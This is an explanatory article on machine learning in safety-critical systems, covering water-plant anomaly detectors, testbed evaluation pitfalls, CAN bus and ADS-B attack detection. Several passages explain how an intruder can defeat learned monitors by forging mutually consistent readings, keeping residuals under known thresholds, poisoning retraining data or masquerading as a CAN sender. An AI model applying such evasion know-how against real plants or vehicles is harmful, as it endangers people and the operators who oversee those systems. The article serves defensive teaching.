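# Machine learning in safety-critical systems as a defence, a means of attack and a source of new weaknesses

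## What are the three roles of machine learning in safety-critical systems?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include water plants, cars and airliners, and computers now control much of what they do. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its behaviour from data, has three roles in these systems. Operators use it to detect attacks, and attackers use it to prepare and carry them out. Manufacturers and operators also build it into the equipment, where it can make mistakes and attackers can deceive it.

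These computers are operational technology (OT), not the information technology (IT) of an office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as systems that directly detect or cause changes by monitoring or controlling devices, processes and events. Its examples include industrial control systems, transport systems and the systems that lock and unlock doors. An IT failure loses or exposes an organisation's data, whereas an OT failure may make something move, overheat or overflow.

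### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from physical harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause, so a corroded valve that bursts is a safety problem even if nobody attacked it. Security is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate interference, such as the theft of a payroll file, which physically harms nobody. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, makes much the same distinction. It uses "safety" only for physical safety and ties "security" to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

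Safety and security can conflict. For example, an electrically locked door to a plant's control room must open in a fire, or the people inside may die, but it must also keep intruders out. If the power fails, the safety engineer wants the lock to release because a fire can take out the power supply, while the security engineer wants it to hold because an intruder can cut the power too. A common compromise is a lock that works only from the outside, with a handle that always opens the door from the inside. This helps people get out but doesn't help firefighters get in.

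Many security measures in operational technology (OT) can make a system less safe. A password on an operator's panel keeps strangers away from the controls, but it can also block an operator who has seconds to stop a machine. Shutting everything down at the first sign of an intruder may be sensible in a bottling plant but is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

### A water plant, a car and an airliner

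Water plants run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run control logic and drive valves, pumps or motors. For example, an engineer may set lower and upper limits of two and four metres for the water level in a tank. The PLC reads the level many times a second, starting the pump when it is below the lower limit and stopping the pump when it is above the upper one. Supervisory computers collect the readings, display them to operators and send new limits to the PLC. Many older industrial protocols do not verify who sent a command, so a PLC may accept a new limit from any machine that can reach it over the network.

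A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control units, that run the brakes, engine, steering and other functions. They exchange messages over the CAN bus, a shared network on which every unit receives every message. Each message begins with an identifier that indicates its content and urgency, but not its sender. A checksum detects messages garbled by electrical noise, but not well-formed messages from the wrong source. An intruder who takes over one unit can therefore make it send false wheel speeds, and the other units on that bus cannot tell from the message that it came from the wrong unit.

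Airliners report their position by ADS-B, short for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast. Each aircraft determines its position, usually from satellite navigation, and broadcasts it by radio about twice a second, along with its identity, altitude and velocity, to ground stations and other aircraft. The broadcasts are unencrypted, so hobbyists with cheap receivers can follow flights on a map. They are also unauthenticated, which means that a message alone does not prove a real aircraft sent it, and controllers need an independent source such as radar to check.

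Adding authentication to such designs is slow because the equipment stays in service for decades and new devices must work with old ones. Patching is also slow because a plant operator has to find a time when the process can stop, and may need the manufacturer to certify the changed configuration first. Known flaws can therefore stay open for years. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats OT separately from IT because OT's performance, reliability and safety requirements limit which security measures are usable. For example, an otherwise good measure can do damage if it delays a control signal.

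Attacks can also cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe, that restoring a backup cannot repair. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed how machines in Iran's nuclear programme ran while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It did substantial damage to the machines before anyone noticed.

### Learned components

The PLC in the water plant follows written rules, so an engineer can read the line that starts the pump when the water level is below two metres and check that it is right. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the component's outputs fit the examples. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and often nobody can read it. Learned components are useful where no engineer could write the rule, as with recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but their behaviour is uncertain on inputs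 unlike those in the training data.

Learned components in these systems come in three kinds, which differ in how much they can do to the physical world:

- Detectors watch and report. An anomaly detector, for example, learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when observations depart from it.
- Perception and control networks sit inside the system's own operation. They interpret a camera image for a car's steering, or compute a command for a machine.
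- Language-model agents read text, use tools and act in several steps towards a goal, such as drafting a maintenance plan from a plant's records.

In industry, predictive models mostly run closer to the machinery than language models do. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models at levels from the sensors up to the site's supervisory systems, and some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves. The agencies find language models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the plant, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

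Different kinds of model also have different weaknesses. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, point out that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads, does not work on an image classifier or an older spam filter. Only a model that processes language can follow a planted instruction. Image classifiers are vulnerable to a comparable attack, adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model give a wrong answer.

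### One pump, three roles

Suppose a water utility records a healthy pump for a year and trains a model to predict its flow from the motor's speed and the pressure at the outlet. The difference between the measured and the predicted flow is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the sensor's flow reading at time t, and ŷ(t) is the model's prediction. The utility raises an alarm whenever the residual exceeds 3 litres per second in either direction, a threshold it chose so that ordinary sensor noise would not trigger the alarm.

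Machine learning can serve as a defence by detecting sensor readings that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose an intruder enters a plant's network and slows a pump, but forges the speed reading so that the operators see nothing odd. From the forged speed, the model predicts a flow of 50 litres per second, but the flow sensor reports 41. The residual of −9 sets off an alarm. The attack is detected because flow depends on pump speed, and the intruder forged only the speed reading. Schröer and colleagues date the first use of machine learning for intrusion detection to 1999.

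An intruder who has the same model can calculate the flow reading that matches any false speed, and forge both. If the intruder also knows the threshold, they can keep a shortfall just under 3 litres per second, which adds up to almost 260 cubic metres of water a day without an alarm. The intruder doesn't need to steal the model if they can get enough of the plant's records to train another one. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn operators who pool process data for AI that anyone who obtains the collection can aim for a more precise engineering effect. They add that readings such as pressure and flow, which may have little value an hour later, can remain in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

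The pump model can also be a weak point. An attacker can manipulate the sensor readings so that the model misjudges them (evasion), or corrupt the records on which the utility retrains the model so that it classifies a reduced flow as normal (poisoning). Schröer and colleagues stress that a model is only one part of a larger software system, and an attacker may be able to get in through an ordinary bug in the surrounding software without touching the model.

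The model can also go wrong without an attacker. If a maintenance crew fits a new impeller, the pump's normal behaviour changes, the model's predictions no longer match it, and false alarms start. The consequences depend on what the utility has connected to the alarm. If the alarm only lights a lamp, a false alarm distracts an operator. If it also stops the pump, a false alarm cuts off the water, and an attacker who cannot reach the pump's controls could stop the pump by provoking the alarm.

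People call machine learning "dual use" because the same model can protect or harm, depending on who uses it and for what. Schröer and colleagues give another example, from malware. A model that generates malicious programs to slip past a detector also produces good training material for a better detector. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a recent criminal case. In June 2026 investigators found that attackers had set up several AI agents to collect attack techniques from published security research, try them against security products in a test environment and report the results. A company testing its own defences would do much the same for a different purpose.

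Unlike dual use, weakness comes with having the model, whatever anyone intends. GAO notes that generative AI, which produces text, code or images, brings new risks that can enlarge the area open to attack even when defenders use it. All three roles can also occur in one incident. If the intruder at the water plant trains a second model to find readings that the utility's detector will accept, the detector is both the defence and the target, and the second model is the means of attack.

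### How governments divide the subject

US agencies have published two classifications that are similar to these three roles but not identical. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines on AI risks to critical infrastructure, based on risk assessments by the agencies responsible for 16 sectors. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, the guidelines divide the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

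*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published by NIST in December 2025, uses different headings: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (withstanding attacks that use AI). For each of these focus areas, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. For instance, deciding how much risk to tolerate has the top priority under Thwart and a middle priority under Secure and Defend.

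| In the pump case | NIST's draft | DHS categories |
|---|---|---|
| The model exposes an intruder | Defend | None |
| The intruder uses a model to look normal | Thwart | Attacks using AI |
| The intruder deceives or corrupts the utility's model | Secure | Attacks targeting AI systems |
| The model fails after a repair, with no attacker | Out of scope, unless it weakens cyber defence | Failures in design and implementation |

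The gaps in the table reflect each document's purpose. DHS was listing risks, so defence has no category of its own. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the sector agencies also identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and named cyber defence among the long-standing problems AI might help with. A utility that used only the three categories would assess the dangers of its pump model but leave out the harm it prevents.

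Megas and colleagues cover defence but exclude everything beyond cybersecurity. They mention model drift, the slow loss of accuracy as conditions change, where it could mislead a defensive tool. They also list power-grid load balancing among the uses of AI that need securing. But if a load-balancing model blacked out a city through its own error, without an intruder, their draft would offer little guidance. For safety-critical systems this is the more serious of the two omissions, because people suffer the same harm whether or not anyone meant it. NIST may fill the gap with a separate profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, for which it released a concept note in April 2026, according to AlgeriaTech News.

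The draft is still unfinished. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records calls for a consistent AI taxonomy and more specific guidance based on risk. NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, using "SI" for "super intelligence", a term it has begun to use in place of "artificial intelligence". It held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, but still lists the comments on the December draft as under review and shows no later version. NIST (2026) has also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

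Neither division has an obvious place for a defence that works as intended but still does harm. If the pump model correctly detects an intruder and the utility's system responds by cutting off a hospital's water, the model has not failed and nobody has attacked it. Calling the automatic response a design failure would stretch the category. Both divisions also sort events by cause, which the operator on duty may not know. A residual of −9 litres per second looks the same whether an intruder slowed the pump or the impeller wore out.

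## How does machine learning detect an attack on an industrial process?

A process-based detector watches a plant's physical readings, such as levels, flows and valve positions, and raises an alarm when they become inconsistent with one another. The water utility's pump model was a simple case, with one reading to predict and a fixed limit on each residual. A real plant may have more than a hundred sensors, and an attacker may change a reading so slowly that no single residual is unusually large. Practical detectors therefore need to combine residuals from many sensors and add them up over time.

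### From readings to an alarm

Training a detector first requires a record of normal operation. Plants usually have one, because a server called a historian stores sensor readings and the states of the actuators, which are the pumps, valves and other devices that act on the process. Engineers mostly train on normal records alone, since few plants have recordings of attacks and the next attack may look different.

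Two kinds of neural network are common. A forecaster predicts the next readings from those of the last few minutes. An autoencoder compresses a set of readings into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to rebuild the original readings from them. It can do this only by using relationships between the readings, such as flow rising with pump speed. When an attack breaks such a relationship, the rebuilt values are wrong. An autoencoder's residual r_t is the measured value minus the rebuilt one.

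With many sensors, the detector has to turn a whole list of residuals into one score. Simply adding them up works badly, because an error of 5 mm means more in a calm tank than in a churning one. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use half the squared Mahalanobis distance, a long-established measure that corrects for this:

e_t = ½ (r_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r_t − μ)

Here r_t is the list of residuals, μ is their average in normal operation, and Σ is a matrix of how much each residual normally varies and which ones vary together. For a single sensor whose residual has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the score is half the square of r_t/σ. A residual of 5 mm scores 12.5 in a tank where σ is 1 mm, and 0.5 in a tank where σ is 5 mm.

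Finally, the detector decides when to raise an alarm. Comparing each residual or score with a threshold works for sudden changes. For slow ones, the detector can keep a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t| − d)

The allowance d is a little larger than the usual size of a residual. In normal operation the sum therefore keeps falling back to zero, but it climbs when the residuals stay larger than d. The zero in the formula stops the sum from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S_t passes a threshold.

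### A tank with a frozen gauge

For example, a tank has a base of 2 square metres. Water flows in at 40 litres a minute and out at 30, so the level should rise by 5 mm a minute. A forecaster has learned this from the records and predicts each new level by adding 5 mm to the last reported one. Ordinary noise causes errors of about 1 mm in its predictions, so the engineers choose a d of 2 mm and a threshold of 15 mm.

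An intruder now freezes the reported level at 700 mm, hoping the tank will overflow while the controller waits for it to fill. Every minute the model predicts 705 mm and the sensor reports 700 mm. The size of the residual is 5 mm, so S_t grows by 3. It reaches 15 after five minutes and 18 after six, when it passes the threshold. By then the real level has risen by only 30 mm.

A rule that checked each reading separately would need a limit below 5 mm to catch this attack, so a splash that threw one reading off by 6 mm would also trigger it. With the cumulative sum, the splash affects two residuals, the one for that reading and the one for the next prediction, which starts from it. Together they add 8 mm to the sum, too little to raise the alarm, and the sum then falls by about 1 mm a minute. A higher threshold would prevent more false alarms from splashes but would delay detection. At 30 mm,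 the alarm for the frozen gauge would come after eleven minutes.

If the inflow equals the outflow, the model predicts a constant level, so the frozen gauge produces no residual until the flows change. As with the pump's alarm limit, an attacker who knows d can also keep the residual just below it.

### Network traffic and physical laws

A process-based detector can only react once an attack has disturbed the readings, which may be late. Detectors that watch network traffic can react earlier. They learn which machines normally exchange messages, what commands they send and how often, and they raise an alarm when, say, an unknown laptop starts sending commands to a PLC. But an intruder who has taken over the operators' workstation may avoid an alarm by sending ordinary-looking commands from it.

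Some network detectors rely on timing, because messages in a wired plant arrive at very regular intervals. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a simulation in which researchers replaced a wired link with a wireless one and left the process unchanged. The standard deviation of the gaps between messages rose from under 0.5 milliseconds on the wired link to over 1.4 milliseconds on a disturbed radio channel, which is enough to trigger false alarms in timing-based products. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) argues for using both process readings and network traffic, since an attack may show up in only one of them.

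Engineers can also write checks from physical laws. A tank's level must change by the inflow minus the outflow, and water cannot flow through a closed valve. These checks, called invariants, need no training data, and when one fails the operator can see which relationship was violated. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that two invariant-based detectors raised no false alarms during normal operation at a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. It adds that false alarms are still possible, and are unlikely only if the invariants cover all aspects of the process.

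Writing those invariants for every plant takes a lot of expert work. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes GeCo, a program meant to reduce that work by deriving readable models of a process from records of its normal operation. The paper reports that GeCo performs on par with expert-derived rules.

### The SWaT testbed

Recordings from the Singapore testbed, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), are among the most widely used data for testing these detectors. SWaT is a small working plant that produces 19 litres of filtered water a minute in six stages, from a raw-water tank through chemical dosing and two kinds of filter to storage. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. They ran it normally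 for seven days and attacked it during the other four.

The team attacked by intercepting messages on the plant's network and changing the values in them. In one attack, which resembles the tank example, they held the reported level of the first tank at 700 mm for 12 minutes and switched off the pump that empties it, so that the tank would overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. In another, they raised the reported level of a later tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes, which made the controller pump water out of a tank that was running low. Given enough time, this could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. *DAICS* (2020) describes a slower attack, in which the reported level fell by only half a millimetre a second but by 210 mm over seven minutes.

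Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, 26 of which changed a single point in a single stage. iTrust, the research centre that runs the testbed, lists 41 on its page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks and PCA* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) notes that when an attack changed the state of a pump or valve, the attackers usually left the change visible in the data. A good result on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an intruder who forges several readings so that they agree with each other.

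The attacks also differ in length. Goh and colleagues give a range of a few minutes to an hour, but *DAICS* puts the longest at nine hours, and Shi and colleagues put it at ten. All the attacks in the recording total only about 15 hours, so a detector can get most of its score by catching the longest one.

### Why random guesses scored well

Researchers usually grade a detector with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged moments that really belong to an attack, and recall (R) is the share of attack moments that the detector flags:

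F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1, but many papers apply a correction called point adjustment before they calculate the score. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, point adjustment counts every moment of that attack as detected. This seems reasonable because an operator who gets one alarm during an attack can respond to it.

Random flags can score well under point adjustment because they are likely to hit a long attack at least once. If a program flags 1% of moments at random, it hits an attack of 500 moments with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Suppose a recording has 50,000 moments, including ten such attacks. The program flags about 50 attack moments and 450 normal ones, so its precision is 10%, its recall is 1%, and its F1 score is about 0.02. Point adjustment then counts every moment of a detected attack as flagged, which raises the correct flags from 50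 to nearly 5,000 and leaves the 450 false ones unchanged. Precision rises to 92% and recall to 99%, for an adjusted F1 score of about 0.95.

The same thing happens on real recordings. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, gave random scores to the moments of the SWaT recording and reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969. The best real method in their comparison, a forecaster called GDN that learns which sensors influence each other, reached 0.935. Without the adjustment, GDN scored 0.81 and the random scores 0.216. A program that flagged every moment would also score about 0.216, because attacks fill about 12% of the test recording.

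Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, had found the same problem. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, their random detector flagged only 0.17% of moments but got an adjusted score of 0.9613, higher than any real detector in the study. Adjusted scores from this period therefore cannot show that one detector is better than another, or that either is better than chance.

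One replacement measure, proposed by Kim and colleagues, credits a whole attack only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 replacements with random detectors on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT. A single random run could not easily score well on any of them. Some failed when Lyu ran many random detectors and kept only the best result, as a researcher might try several random seeds and publish the luckiest. On one measure, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings. Measures built on precision and recall mostly held up.

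### From a simulator to a real plant

Even a detector that has been soundly evaluated on a testbed may perform differently elsewhere. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels of readings. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to recordings of normal operation from both. The main results use disturbances that stay within each channel's allowed range and so don't trigger an ordinary limit alarm.

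Every detector had to keep its false alarms to 0.1% of normal moments. The table gives the share of disturbed moments that the best detector in each of two families flagged under that limit. The classical family consists of older, mostly statistical methods, and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and a forecaster.

| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
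|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Small, plausible changes to operators' settings | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant, where they never flagged more than 12% of disturbed moments. The classical family reached 1.00 on seven of the nine disturbances there. One of its members, principal component analysis, is close to a simple autoencoder. It finds the few combinations of readings that explain most of the normal variation and measures the variation they leave unexplained. Replay defeated every detector on both processes, as expected, since each replayed reading was normal when first recorded.

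Blakely's results also show why plant operators may want more than one kind of detector. One classical detector, which measures only how fast readings change, rated frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones, because healthy sensors always show some noise. Principal component analysis, which uses the values themselves, separated the same frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.

These results don't show that neural networks are worse in general. The sodium facility ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better than classical ones in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The disturbances existed only in the recordings, so no controller reacted to them, and no attacker adapted to the detector. The detection rates are also measured per moment rather than per attack, so a detector that flags 12% of the moments in a long attack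 may still alert somebody. A buyer can still conclude that a detection rate from a simulator is a poor guide to the rate on their own plant.

### Why most alarms are false

Because attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose a detector checks a plant once a minute for a year, or 525,600 times, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal minutes. The plant suffers one 60-minute attack, and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging each minute of it. On average, the detector would raise about 526 false alarms and 54 true ones.

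- True alarms: 60 × 0.9 = 54
- False alarms: 525,540 × 0.001 ≈ 526
- Share of alarms that are real: 54 / (54 + 526) ≈ 9%

Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to intrusion detection in 2000. In general, if a fraction p of all checks fall within attacks, the detector flags a fraction D of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction F of the rest, the share of real alarms is:

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

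Since p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on F than on D. In the example, perfect detection would raise that share only to about 10%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half. The share can be even lower when counted by incident, because the 54 true alarms all belong to one attack, while the false ones may be hundreds of separate events that someone has to investigate.

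The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector checks. Blakely's detectors could check every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and one of 1% means about 29.

A simple remedy is to raise an alarm only after two consecutive flags. If false alarms are independent of each other, the chance that two consecutive normal minutes are both flagged is 0.001 × 0.001, or about one such pair in two years of checks. The detector would still detect the 60-minute attack, usually within its first few minutes.

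But false alarms are rarely random. A change like the pump's new impeller can keep the residuals high for days, so the second flag follows the first. Shi and colleagues took the residuals of five detectors on SWaT, applied their common score, and set a threshold that 1% of normal training moments exceeded. In the later test recording, four of the five detectors exceeded it during 78% to 80% of normal moments. At one check a minute, that would be more than 1,100 false flags a day. The fifth, GeCo, exceeded it during 1.3%. These results are for the common score, not the alarm rules that came with each detector, but they show that a false-alarm rate from training data may not hold in operation.

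Setting the threshold from recent readings can help. For one of the four detectors, it reduced false flags to 3.3% of normal moments while still flagging 71% of attack moments. With GDN, it still flagged 10.4% of normal moments and caught only 16% of attack moments. A detector that learns from recent data can also come to treat a long attack as normal. In tests by Shi and colleagues, this happened to several detectors during SWaT's ten-hour attack.

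Tests on HAI, a testbed that joins real control equipment to a simulated process, showed a related trade-off. The researchers used two methods to turn GDN's residuals into alarms, each with a threshold meant to give 0.5% false flags. One method caught 72% of attack moments but raised more than four times as many false flags as intended. The other kept to the intended rate but caught 38% of attack moments.

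### What operators do with the alarms

Machine-learning detectors are still uncommon in working plants, so evidence about their everyday use comes largely from interviews. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect industrial control systems for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*. Many had less trouble raising alarms than handling them afterwards, such as finding their cause. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology also held back adoption. They recommend trial projects in which operators can see how a model works.

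Office security teams have more experience with automated alarms than plant operators do. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms, which people must check by hand. A plant operator has less time for such checks because they may also be running the process.

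Even a correct alarm may leave the operator unsure what to do, because a residual does not show what caused it. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 plant engineers, security experts and testbed researchers, who described very different responses to faults and attacks. A fault needs a repair, whereas an attack may require isolating part of the plant and preserving evidence. The paper warns that if a plant treats every anomaly as an attack, a broken sensor could shut down a whole unit at great cost.

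Grouping alarms can reduce their number without making the detector less sensitive. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) examines the false alarms of one neural detector on SWaT. Excluding duplicates, the detector raised seven false alarms in the plant's first stage. Four were reactions to attacks on other stages, two were delayed reactions to attacks that had already ended, and one was unrelated to any attack. A system that merged alarms close together in time, across all stages, could have linked the other six to real attacks.

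Operators also need to know where to look first, but a typical neural detector raises an alarm without identifying the sensor or actuator responsible. Attribution methods estimate how much each reading contributed to the alarm, so that an operator can start with the most likely device. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, adapted eight such methods to industrial detectors and examined which properties of an attack affect the methods' accuracy. Operators can also give priority to an alarm that a second source supports. Wolsing (2026), in a dissertation on industrial intrusion detection, combines several detectors to improve detection and reduce false alarms. Shibbir and Tosh (2026), in *ProvICS*, supply data for such combinations from a testbed that records a chemical reactor's process readings and network messages, along with the activity of programs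 on the supervisory computer and the PLC.

The quickest remedy for false alarms is to add an exception for whatever caused the last one. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate in collections of hand-written detection rules and tend to stay there. Each exception reduces the number of alarms, but the detector will also miss any attack that fits it.

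## How does machine learning detect attacks on cars and aircraft?

Detectors in cars and aircraft look for readings that contradict each other, as detectors in water plants mostly do. They must also help establish who sent a message, because neither the CAN bus in cars nor ADS-B in aircraft authenticates senders. They therefore examine when the message arrived, whether it fits with other messages, and the physical properties of the signal that carried it.

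### What a CAN message reveals

A standard CAN message contains an 11-bit identifier and up to 8 bytes of data. If two control units start sending at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Each identifier normally belongs to one unit, which sends it at fixed intervals. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an engine computer that sends the engine speed, vehicle speed and odometer reading in one message 20 times a second.

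A detector can learn three properties of this traffic:

- Timing: how often each identifier appears, and in what order.
- Content: which values normally occur together. The four wheel speeds should be similar, for instance, and the reversing lights should match the gear.
- Fingerprints of the sender: each unit's circuits produce slightly different voltages, and each unit's clock runs slightly fast or slow.

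Message timing is the easiest to use because it requires no knowledge of what a message means. Message content is harder to use because carmakers keep the encoding of the data secret and change it between car models, so researchers often have to work it out from recordings.

Clock fingerprints rely on small timing errors adding up. If a unit's clock runs fast by 100 parts per million, a message due every 10 ms goes out every 9.999 ms. The difference is too small to notice in a single gap, but after 10 seconds the unit is a millisecond ahead of schedule. If another unit takes over the message and its clock runs slow by 50 parts per million, the lead starts to shrink by half a millisecond every 10 seconds. A detector that tracks the lead can spot the change of sender even if the message's content looks normal. But voltages and clock speeds change with temperature, so the detector has to allow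 for some drift.

### Injected messages and silenced senders

Suppose a brake unit sends a message 100 times a second. An intruder who controls another unit sends a false copy straight after each genuine one. The bus now carries 200 of these messages a second, and a detector that counts them raises an alarm. The detector has to count the messages for each identifier separately, because the extra messages hardly change the total on the bus.

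The intruder has to keep sending false messages because the brake unit is still sending correct ones. In a masquerade attack, the intruder first silences the brake unit and then sends false messages in its place, 100 times a second. The message count is normal again, so a detector that only counts messages misses the attack. A content detector could still catch it if the false values disagree with other messages, and a fingerprint detector could catch it because a different unit is sending.

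Masquerade attacks take much more skill than injection attacks, but Verma and colleagues note that the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used one in their remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee.

### Tests on real cars

Verma and colleagues recorded the ROAD dataset at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to test detectors against both kinds of attack. It contains about three hours of normal traffic and 33 attack recordings, all from one car whose make they kept secret. During the attacks, somebody drove the car on a dynamometer, which has rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. In one attack the team sent four contradictory wheel speeds, and the accelerator stopped working. In others they made the speedometer show its maximum, lit the coolant warning, or set the reversing lights so that they did not match the gear.

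The team made the masquerade recordings by deleting the genuine messages from recordings of injection attacks. Every remaining message did travel on the bus, and the team had seen its effect on the car. But the recordings can't show how the car would have reacted if the genuine sender had stopped transmitting.

Some of these masquerades are much easier to detect than others. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) ranks the false wheel speed attack as the easiest and the reversing light attack as the hardest. This makes sense because the first breaks the agreement between four values, while the second changes a single bit.

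*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) tests five detectors on seven public datasets, including ROAD. Two of the detectors, CANShield and CANet, decode the messages into signals and try to reconstruct them, like the autoencoders used in plants. CANShield arranges the recent history of many signals in a grid and processes it like an image. CANet gives each identifier its own small network with a memory, then combines the results. The table shows the settings that gave each detector its best F1 score on ROAD and on CrySyS, a dataset that a Budapest laboratory recorded from another car.

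| Detector | ROAD: attack data flagged | ROAD: normal data flagged | CrySyS: attack data flagged | CrySyS: normal data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANShield | 55.8% | 0.2% | 80.5% | 49.9% |
| CANet | 47.8% | 25.9% | 16.9% | 2.3% |

CANShield's false-alarm rates can be calculated from its detection rate and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attack data flagged and the share of normal data not flagged. On ROAD it missed almost half the attack data but raised few false alarms. But at one decision a second, even a rate of 0.2% would mean about seven false alarms per hour of driving. On CrySyS it flagged half of the normal data, which would make it useless in a car. Koltai and colleagues could also compare settings on labelled attacks, which a carmaker facing a new attack could not do.

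A simpler detector, which learns the normal range of message frequencies and related statistics, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.5% on ROAD. Across the datasets, its F1 score was 0.94 on attacks that flood the bus and 0.90 on injected messages, but only 0.34 on manipulated signals and 0.06 when a sender stopped transmitting. The last score is surprising, because a missing message is a change in timing, and it shows that a detector may miss attacks that its type of data should reveal.

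### From one car to another

ROAD and CrySyS contain different attacks as well as different cars, so the table cannot show how much the car itself affects detection. Koltai and colleagues allowed a better comparison by testing detectors on the same attacks in an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. One detector learns which vehicle states usually occur together. Its F1 score was 0.89 on the Clio but 0.30 on the Astra, where its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The detector based on message frequencies varied less, with F1 scores of 0.85 on the Clio and 0.79 on the Astra.

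These results are limited because the dataset's creators made most of the attacks by editing recordings, and a message added afterwards does not compete with other messages for the bus. The edits were the same for both cars, though, so the difference in results probably comes from the cars' normal traffic. A carmaker would have to test a detector separately on each model, even if the method had worked well on the last one.

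A detector can also score well on a single dataset without detecting attacks. Verma and colleagues found that in one of the most widely used datasets, from a Hyundai Sonata, the normal recordings came from a moving car and the attack recordings from a stationary one, so a detector could do well by recognising whether the car was moving.

### False aircraft and false positions

An air traffic controller's screen can show a false ADS-B track for two reasons. An attacker on the ground may broadcast false messages in the name of a real or non-existent aircraft. Or the attacker may spoof a real aircraft's satellite navigation by sending it false signals, so that the aircraft calculates a wrong position and broadcasts it in a genuine message. Authentication would help against the false messages but not against spoofing, because the real aircraft would sign the wrong position.

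Jamming is a cruder attack. It drowns out the satellite signals, which are extremely weak when they reach a receiver, so the aircraft cannot calculate a position at all.

Multilateration can expose both kinds of false track because it locates the transmitter without using the position in the message. Several ground receivers record when the same message arrives. For any two receivers, i and j:

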